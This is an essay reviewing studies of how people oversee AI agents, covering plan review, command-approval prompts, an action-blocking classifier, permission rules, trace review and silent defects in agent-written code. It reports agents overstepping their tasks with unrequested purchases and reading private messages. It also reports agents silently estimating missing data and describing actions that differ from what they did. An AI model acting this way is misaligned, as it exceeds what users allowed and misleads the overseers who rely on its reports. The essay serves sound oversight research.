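Ghosh and colleagues compared each person's written feedback with the planted fault. They counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if questions. That difference was statistically reliable, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for groups of this size means a gap of roughly 20 percentage points at most. No other difference in overreliance was reliable, so the raw results don't show that either kind of question works better than a Proceed button with no question.

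People who answered the assumptions question were also more likely than the no-question group to change their rating of whether the work was ready (V = 0.12), but this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals. A person could change their rating without having found the fault.

The main result is harder to interpret because of a statistical model in the paper's appendix, which adjusts accuracy for the task and for each person's thinking style and experience with AI. In this model, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy (33%), followed by the group asked both questions (42%), the group asked no question (52%) and the what-if group (58%), which is the exact reverse of the order in the raw results. The model also estimates higher accuracy on the tasks with planted faults, while in the raw results accuracy was lower on those tasks.

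The model was probably predicting mistakes, which the paper mislabelled as correct answers. If so, the assumptions question cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, but if the labels are right, it made people less accurate. Even if the labels are wrong, the difference between asking the assumptions question and asking no question was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assumptions question is a promising remedy, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

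Overall workload didn't differ reliably among the four groups, but people found the assumptions question alone less mentally demanding than the assumptions and what-if questions together. They rated the combination as the most helpful, although it didn't reliably reduce overreliance. Helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of question on their own didn't differ reliably. A firm that chose its forcing function by asking staff which was most helpful might therefore add work without catching more faults.

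### What the questions did to people's reading

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people think aloud as they worked with the assumptions question, with the what-if questions and without any question. Before any question appeared, only four read the plan first. Five went straight to the draft, and three used the plan as a reference when needed. Seven didn't look at the source material until the AI had produced its work.

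Both kinds of question made people go back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed the analysis of product reviews because they didn't know where to start checking it. The assumptions question led them to a step that relied on information the AI hadn't been given. Another realised that a plan favoured one group's point of view, although that wasn't part of the task.

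Six of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question. One said that what-if "interrupted my thought process", and another called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful". The participants reviewed the same two tasks under all three conditions, so they already knew the material by the later rounds. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence of which question helps people find more faults on a first reading.

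For the invoice plan, a good question would be "What is the agent assuming about customers whose invoices are marked unpaid?" Answering it might remind the manager that some of them dispute their bills, which no widget on her screen would do. But people in the experiment had to answer a question about only one step, which they chose themselves. The manager could choose the message template, give a sensible answer and never think about the filter that decides who receives an email. A designer could prevent that by attaching the question to the filter.

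GPT-4o wrote the suggested answers, so they could include only assumptions it was able to identify. If a model can work out that "unpaid" might include disputed bills, it can put that warning at the top of the plan without quizzing the manager. The question is most useful when the manager has information the model lacks, and then she has to write her own answer.

She would also have to answer the question every month. The participants answered it for five tasks in about an hour, and on average they looked at more steps than they had to. Nobody has tested whether people still look at extra steps after answering the same question about the same plan eleven times.

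### Who improves a plan

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. In one exercise, the participants had to improve a plan, supposedly written by an AI agent, without using AI themselves. The plan was for a study of which employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and whether using it was associated with more or fewer meetings and emails. The researchers had planted five faults in the plan.

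| Fault in the plan | People who caught it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| It removed everyone who didn't use Copilot, so nobody could calculate what share of staff did | 12 |
| It compared departments but not levels of seniority | 10 |
| It measured use only by the number of active days | 9 |
| It treated any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 |
| It presented the correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 |

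Together they caught 39 of a possible 100 faults, which is far better than the 10% to 20% of people who repaired the currency plan. Several differences may explain this. These reviewers were professionals, they were paid $100 for a two-hour session, they were asked whether the plan was good, and many of them knew something about data analysis.

About half the participants noticed that the plan ignored seniority or relied on a single measure of use. Both faults are omissions, which are usually hard to find by reading a plan. But the participants could compare the plan with a list of the relevant data columns, which included seniority and two other measures of Copilot use. This result supports adding lines about disputes and bank payments to the invoice plan.

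The participants then reviewed a finished analysis with the same five faults and three new ones. This time they caught 28 of a possible 100 instances of the original five. This doesn't prove that faults are easier to find in a plan, because the participants may not have bothered to repeat criticisms they had just made. Three people caught one of the new faults. Nobody caught the other two, which were a mismatch between the code and its description and a write-up that never mentioned that the correlations were practically zero. To find either, a reader had to compare a claim with the evidence, and a plan approved before the run can't contain that evidence.

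People from different professions improved different things. Designers questioned the purpose of the study and its charts, product managers asked what the final product would be and who would read it, and data scientists and engineers started with the method. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the plan's planted faults experts and novices each caught. Their evidence on expertise comes from a longer exercise in which the participants worked with an agent.

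### Experts, novices and a missing label

In that exercise, participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. The agent tended to fill the gap by inventing a label from facts such as working hours and then predicting the label from the same facts, which produced a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more.

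Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their own ratings of their skills and experience. Three experts and six novices began by pasting the instructions into the agent. Four experts and one novice explored the data and broke the problem into parts. Only four participants, all experts, gave the agent critical guidance when they reviewed its work.

Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had the circular label in their work, including four experts. None of the 11 noticed it. One expert gave the job to several agents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time to review the result. On questions about what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero.

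Careful work was slow, and people who understood their analysis well had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. One designer asked the agent to make a plan from the instructions and then asked whether the result met all the requirements. The designer finished everything but couldn't explain how the model worked and hadn't realised that the label was missing. An office manager who asks her agent whether its plan is complete may get a similarly reassuring answer.

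Trust in AI had no clear relationship with the quality of the work. People who were more comfortable delegating tended to be more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no more complete or valid. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them is therefore a better test of a firm's reviews than asking reviewers how confident they are.

People's descriptions of their own habits are also unreliable. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. Participants in the AMBIPOM study, by a different team also called He and colleagues, rated their habit of verifying AI output at 5.3 out of 7 and their trust in it at only 3.6, but they checked less as they grew tired.

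Ma and colleagues studied only 20 people from one company, so they treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The findings suggest that a firm should choose a reviewer who knows about what the plan depends on. For example, the bookkeeper is most likely to notice that the invoice plan has no step for checking the bank, even if the manager is better at wording the reminder.

### From paid participants to an office manager

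Participants in the errands experiment had little reason to check carefully. They earned £8.10 an hour for an estimated half-hour of work, plus five pence, or about 22 seconds' pay, for each good plan and each correct result. The manager could lose a customer and so might read more carefully. But higher stakes may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. In the experiment, people who thought a task was riskier trusted the plan less, but their trust matched its quality slightly less well. This comparison can't isolate the effect of risk, because the three riskiest errands were also the three with flawed plans.

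Faulty plans were also common in these studies. Half the plans for errands were flawed, as were three of the five plans for writing tasks. If 95% of the invoice agent's plans are right, the manager sees a wrong one less than once a year on average. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how closely she would be paying attention by the time one appeared.

The participants reviewed plans for someone else's errands, with that person's account numbers and travel dates, and everything they needed to know about the request was on the screen. The manager knows things that aren't on her screen, such as the month of grace, so she should do better than they did with the cut-off date. But she also has a deadline and a preference about the wording, which could distract her from the filter.

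The writing tasks involved nothing irreversible, since anyone can revise a bad summary. The currency trades and card payments would have been hard to undo in real life, but participants knew they were simulated. Participants therefore had no reason to slow down at the last moment, as a manager about to email forty customers might.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they didn't test steering, because participants had no wishes of their own to impose on the plans. They therefore can't show whether adjusting one part of a plan makes people overlook faults in another. To find out, researchers could give office staff a plan for their own work with one setting they would want to change and a different one that is wrong. Half the staff could edit the plan, and the other half could only approve or reject it. If editing distracts people from checking, those who could edit would miss the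 wrong setting more often.

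## Earlier experiments on adjusting or approving a machine's proposal

Researchers ran simpler versions of that comparison long before AI agents wrote plans. They gave people a forecast or flight route generated by a machine and varied how much each person could change it. In related experiments, pilots had to approve what the automation was about to do, and writers edited drafts from a language model.

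### A forecast that people could nudge

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In their first experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and they could rely on a statistical model that used the same facts. They knew the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

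In a group that had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, with no changes allowed, 32% chose the model. That share was 76% in a group that could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% in a group that could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change them at all, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. Moving a forecast by two percentiles does little to correct an error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to fix it.

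The sizes of the changes suggest the same thing. People who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three limits. Dietvorst and colleagues were surprised that people with tighter limits didn't use almost all of the adjustment they were allowed, since those with the loosest limit moved forecasts by five percentiles. The range of the control may have influenced people as much as any error they thought they saw. But these averages could also come from people leaving some forecasts unchanged and moving others by the full amount allowed.

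### More satisfied, but no more accurate

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made better forecasts than people who couldn't. The third experiment shows that they did better because more of them used the model. For the first ten forecasts, its 818 participants had no choice of method. Half had to accept the model's numbers, a quarter could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

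Both groups that could make changes were more satisfied with the process than the group that couldn't, and limiting the changes made no noticeable difference to satisfaction. Limited changes left the forecasts about as accurate as the model's, while unlimited changes made them slightly but reliably less accurate (an average bonus of 18 cents instead of 19).

Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more.

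| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with free changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. People chose their own method, so the table may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly offered each person either limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

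Adjusting the model's forecasts also improved people's opinion of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had had to use them unchanged. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had also not seen how bad theirs would be. The extra trust did no harm here because the model was better than the people. A manager who has just moved a plan's send step to Monday might also trust the plan more, even if it contains a bad filter.

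Dietvorst and colleagues recommend that managers let staff make limited adjustments to an algorithm's output so that they will accept the algorithm. Adjustment also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts. The share who chose to use them rose from 21% to 41% when participants could change them. If a firm adds editing widgets to its plan screen, staff may well use the agent more and like it better, but that would not show how many wrong plans they catch.

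A limit on edits might have prevented some of the damage in the errands experiment, where people spoiled sound plans by editing them, but it would also prevent good repairs. For example, the manager has to move the cut-off date by 30 days to correct it, so with a ten-day limit some customers would still get a reminder they shouldn't.

### When the person knows something the machine doesn't

Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the same nine facts as the model, so they had little to add. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people who have important information the algorithm lacks can sometimes improve a forecast by making large changes, and they cite research by Robert Fildes and others.

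The month of grace is information of that kind. If the manager changes the cut-off date because she knows the rule, her value is better than the agent's, and the firm should want her to have a control for entering it. The forecasting results are a reason to be wary of a different sort of edit, where a person changes a value because it feels a little high. The two edits look the same on the screen. A box for entering the reason for a change would help a firm tell them apart later, and the agent could also use a reason like "customers get a month" next time.

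### Routes around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested something closer to an agent's plan. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a program for rerouting a flight around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start.

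In one of the four cases, the computer suggested a poor route, between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have grown together. A route further west was better. The program had treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk that a cautious pilot would see in flying between the storms.

| Version of the program | Pilots who worked out more than one kind of route | Pilots who chose the poor route |
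|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sketching and limits | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sketching, limits and automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The gap between one pilot and four is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time if the two versions made no difference. The differences in the middle column are more interesting and are statistically reliable. Pilots who received a suggestion explored alternatives more than the other pilots did, yet four of them still took the poor route.

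Several of these pilots drew the western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. With no other candidate in mind, they went back to the computer's suggestion without thinking hard about the storms beside it. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a word for this. The pilots did check, but they held their own alternative to a stricter standard than the route already on the screen.

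Another case suggests why sketching might protect people. A storm blocked the way, and the computer's route passed close to its northern edge. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took that one. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, while six stayed further from the storm. Both choices were acceptable. The sketchers built their routes one leg at a time and had to zoom in on the map to choose each one, so they could see how near the storm would be. Many of the others looked at a finished line on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. The researchers also hadn't foreseen that an uncertain forecast would matter in this case.

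Sketching also led to mistakes that the computer would have avoided. In a case with headwinds to the south, four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers hadn't looked at the winds. All but one of the other 20 pilots went north. In the Texas case, one sketcher flew around the whole storm to the east and burned 24% more fuel than the western route needed. That sketcher had no help from the computer, decided on each leg separately, and never compared the whole route with another.

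For the invoice agent, this is an argument for having the manager build the part of the plan where her judgment matters most. She could choose the customers from a list of overdue accounts and let the agent write and send the emails. She would take longer and might leave out someone who should get a reminder, but she would have to look at the accounts.

Layton and colleagues proposed a compromise: the computer shows the best route on each side of the storm, and the pilot has to choose between them. They expected this to make pilots look at the weather but hadn't tested it, and they warned that pilots might stop thinking about other routes. Similarly, an invoice agent could offer one list of everyone marked "unpaid" and another that leaves out disputed bills. The customers who appear only on the first list are the ones the manager needs to think about. Like the extra fields discussed earlier,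 this works only if someone already suspects that disputes matter.

### Consent in the cockpit

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested automation that acts only after a person agrees. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots needed to notice before they let the automation proceed. They often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they could have stopped.

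*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict the pilots faced. A goal conflict is already present in the instruction, as when a controller tells a pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction but does less or more than the pilot expects, or something different. Pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts than goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

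Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, because a new runway often means a new approach. If the aircraft is only moving across to a parallel runway, the limits still apply, but pilots often don't notice that they are gone. Pilots tend to check the indicators that would confirm what they expect, and they have no reason to look at something they didn't ask the computer to change.

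This is the closest these older studies come to showing that a person can adjust one part of a plan and miss a fault in another. But the pilot's own edit causes the fault, so it doesn't show that editing distracts people from errors that were already there. The what-if and AMBIPOM studies found that language models can cause the same problem when they rewrite a plan. After each edit, an agent should therefore list everything that changed, including what the user didn't ask for. If the manager corrects the date and the screen also shows "Send step changed from drafts to immediate", she can see that change without having expected it.

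Automatic data entry can also remove a chance to notice an error. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently from the same project, in which some pilots had a system that loaded controllers' instructions straight into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or looked for a fault in the autopilot. A plan with every field already filled in saves the manager similar work and may reduce her awareness in a similar way.

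Typing a value does not guarantee the intended result either. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, had accepted a late change of approach and were short of time. They wanted to fly to a point called Rozo and entered "R", which the flight computer used for a beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise it. The flight ended in a fatal crash. Like "unpaid", "R" was a valid entry, but the crew meant one thing by it and the computer used it for another.

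*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation made pilots worse at detecting conflicts, so distrust doesn't seem to be a remedy. The paper's explanation is that pilots couldn't predict what the automation would do and got too little feedback about what it was doing. A suspicious manager with the same four fields would have much the same problem.

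More information helps only if people can find the relevant part. In another simulator result that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error missed that evidence because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. A preview of forty customers could have the same problem if a dispute appears as a small code in the seventh column.

### Editing a machine's draft

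People also adjust proposals when they edit AI text, and experimenters can count every change. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, with incentives to do it well. Some received an abstract written by a person and others one written by AI, and only some were told which. Other researchers then voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts.

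Authors who didn't know the source made fewer edits to the AI abstracts, which they found more readable, than to the human ones. Once they knew the source, they edited both kinds a similar amount, mainly because they changed the human abstracts less. How much they edited therefore depended partly on how smoothly the text read and where they thought it came from, neither of which shows whether the text contains a mistake.

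Many of the edits were stylistic. In one AI abstract about software for shaping 3D objects, an author replaced "achieve" with "provide" and "issues" with "challenges". Reviewers' decisions were correlated with the number of edits, and careful style changes improved an abstract's chances with reviewers when its author knew it was AI-written. But an author can make such changes without checking whether the abstract's claims are true.

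Rewards can change how much of an AI's draft people keep. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant. Some people could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with the assistant, people rewarded for originality kept less of its text word for word, and their writing varied more from person to person. The increase in variety was clear for the pitches, but for the stories it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

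The AI's drafts still influenced the final texts. Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). They controlled every word they submitted, and their edits made the texts much less alike than the AI's drafts, but by most measures the texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions, so the manager may not become more independent of the agent with practice.

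The forecasting experiments found a similar effect. People who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up an average of 8.2 percentiles away from it, compared with 18.7 for people who made their forecasts without seeing it. This effect is called anchoring, where an initial value pulls later judgments towards it. Here it improved the forecasts because the model was more accurate than the people. If the model had been systematically wrong, anchoring would have carried its error into their forecasts.

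Rewards affect what people do, so it is fair to object to experiments in which careless participants had nothing to lose. It is less clear that rewards would make people check. A writer can be original without finding mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues paid for accuracy but still found that people often made the model's forecasts worse. The two bonuses in the writing experiments differed in their rules as well as their purpose, since only the most original entries won the first, while everyone who reached a set standard received the second. A firm that rewarded the manager for changing plans would probably get more changes, but to get more checking it would have to reward her for finding real errors.

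### How far the comparison with a plan holds

Each experiment resembles a different part of the invoice plan. The message template is prose, which the manager can judge by reading it, because the customer will receive the same text. The cut-off date is a single number that the manager can adjust, like a forecast.

The filter and the steps are more like a flight route, because they depend on one another and a single weak point can spoil an otherwise sensible plan. The manager's task is harder in one respect, since the pilots had a map showing both the route and the weather, and she has only the settings. But she has more time than a crew in flight and can leave the plan until tomorrow.

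Approving the plan resembles management by consent, and the delay before anything happens makes them more alike. Olson points out that data entered before an aircraft leaves the gate may not affect the flight until many hours later, when the crew are less likely to connect the result with the entry. On long flights, a relief crew may be monitoring instructions that somebody else typed. Similarly, if the manager approves the plan on Friday for Monday morning, a colleague may see the first angry reply instead.

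The machines have changed more than the tasks have. The route planner couldn't reason about an uncertain forecast, whereas a current language model can read a note about a dispute and mention it without being asked, so it should make fewer poor proposals. But even though a flight computer follows fixed rules that pilots can study in training, most pilots in one survey that Olson cites had been surprised by their automation. An agent may handle the same request differently from one month to the next, so the manager would find it even harder to predict.

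## Experiments on approving single actions, watching runs and checking results

Someone who can't tell from a plan what an agent will do can still step in later, by approving each action, watching the run or checking the results. Researchers have measured how many errors people catch at each of these stages, though mostly with different tasks and agents.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

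The largest of these experiments concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

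Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, a model that reviews each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how often either the testers or the classifier caught a command that the other allowed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

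| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where human review was most needed. Having both review every command would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to just 943. A person who saw only the commands the classifier had allowed might do better, or might assume they were safe.

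Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Some of the testers' decline may be because those who got through more prompts were quicker to approve things from the start. An office manager who approves forty emails one after another would be close to 50 prompts by the end of a single run.

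Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and each saw one obvious danger. A subtle mistake might be harder for both people and the classifier to catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked, which a firm would need to know to compare the drawbacks of the two methods. The testers saw no plan, so the 13.6% isn't a catch rate for plan review. Someone who had just read a plan might notice a command that didn't belong in it.

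Prompts for single commands also give people little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that plans and side-by-side file comparisons give reviewers the most information, while most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a person asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't tell from the prompt what the script will do. The office manager has less of this problem, because reading an email reveals most of what sending it will do.

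### Setting rules first or deciding each time

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared decisions made before a run with decisions made during it. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

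Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The rest began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
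| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model filters, person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Setting rules first blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically. The difference between setting rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference between setting rules and using the model's filter was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

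A decision made before the run can work well if it is firm. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both unrequested actions in that category without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The office manager could rule out the reminder in advance with "never email a customer who disputes a bill", whereas with "ask me about disputed bills" she might approve it on a busy afternoon.

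People who approved every action in this study caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or recipient, and the whole day took only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so people soon had reason to be suspicious. Results varied widely between actions. Of those approving every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

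Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since many travellers would welcome the call. But participants in the rules group also approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They had no real money or privacy at stake, which may have made it easier to say yes.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a box already ticked to share their data. The study had 16 tasks, each with a different manipulation. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they objected to what the agent was doing.

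In ten of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising. In four others, everyone avoided it either way, and in the remaining two, people avoided it less often when supervising. Tang and colleagues count 14 tasks as improvements, including the four ties. Each rate comes from only about a dozen people, so the smaller differences mean little.

Much of this success was probably due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time. The five that Operator asked about are a better test of what a person adds.

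| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional account made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, supervisors avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they did the tasks themselves. They still let almost half of the manipulations through at points where a careful agent had asked them.

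Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had selected. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

Many participants stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the task unfinished. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often such cautious supervisors would stop a sound run. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, while a manager who has delegated her invoices probably has other work.

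### Reading the record of a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace (a record of an agent's steps, explanations and screenshots). Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, the web agent with an editable plan.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could use all of Magentic-UI's controls, from editing the plan to checking the final answer. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza was still wrong, as were five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

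In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed that. Reviewing the plan would not have revealed the estimated price, because the agent estimated it only after its search failed. Similarly, an invoice agent could guess a customer's email address from the company's website if the address were missing from the ledger.

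The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each design on different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. But people's explanations suggest that those shown the flowchart often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent's plan can therefore mislead people when they use it to judge the result, as well as when they approve it.

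For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, using this version for half and the ordinary trace for the other half. The published averages imply the following counts.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with requirements and assumptions |
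|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design saved time and may have prevented a couple of false alarms, but people using it caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one. This may be because the design relied on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the design marked it as met. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. The manager should therefore compare the sent emails with the ledger instead of reading the agent's summary of them.

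The 54% catch rate is much higher than the repair rate in the errands experiment, where 10% to 20% of people repaired the faulty currency plan. Participants who checked answers had a finished answer, about five minutes for each one and free use of the web, and many did the task again themselves. They also knew their job was to decide whether the answer was right. At their pace of almost four minutes an answer, checking forty reminders would take about two and a half hours.

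Some errors are easier to find in the steps than in the result. In one task from *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old ones before adding more. The error was hard to see in the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the workflow showed that the two steps weren't connected. A similar diagram would help with an invoice agent that looked up disputes but never used them to remove anyone from the list.

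### Results that look right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how people check an agent's work when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Pattie Maes, who defended software agents in the 1997 debate, is a co-author. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

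Participants readily recognised the errors that made a test fail, and they couldn't move on until the tests passed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17% of these, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants went beyond running the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the check was generic, such as rerunning the same example or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two other defects in less targeted ways.

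In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero, and would recognize the mistake if they knew the balance should be zero. Similarly, the manager could test a particular risk by checking the sent folder for a customer she knows is disputing a bill, rather than relying on a generic check such as counting forty well-written emails.

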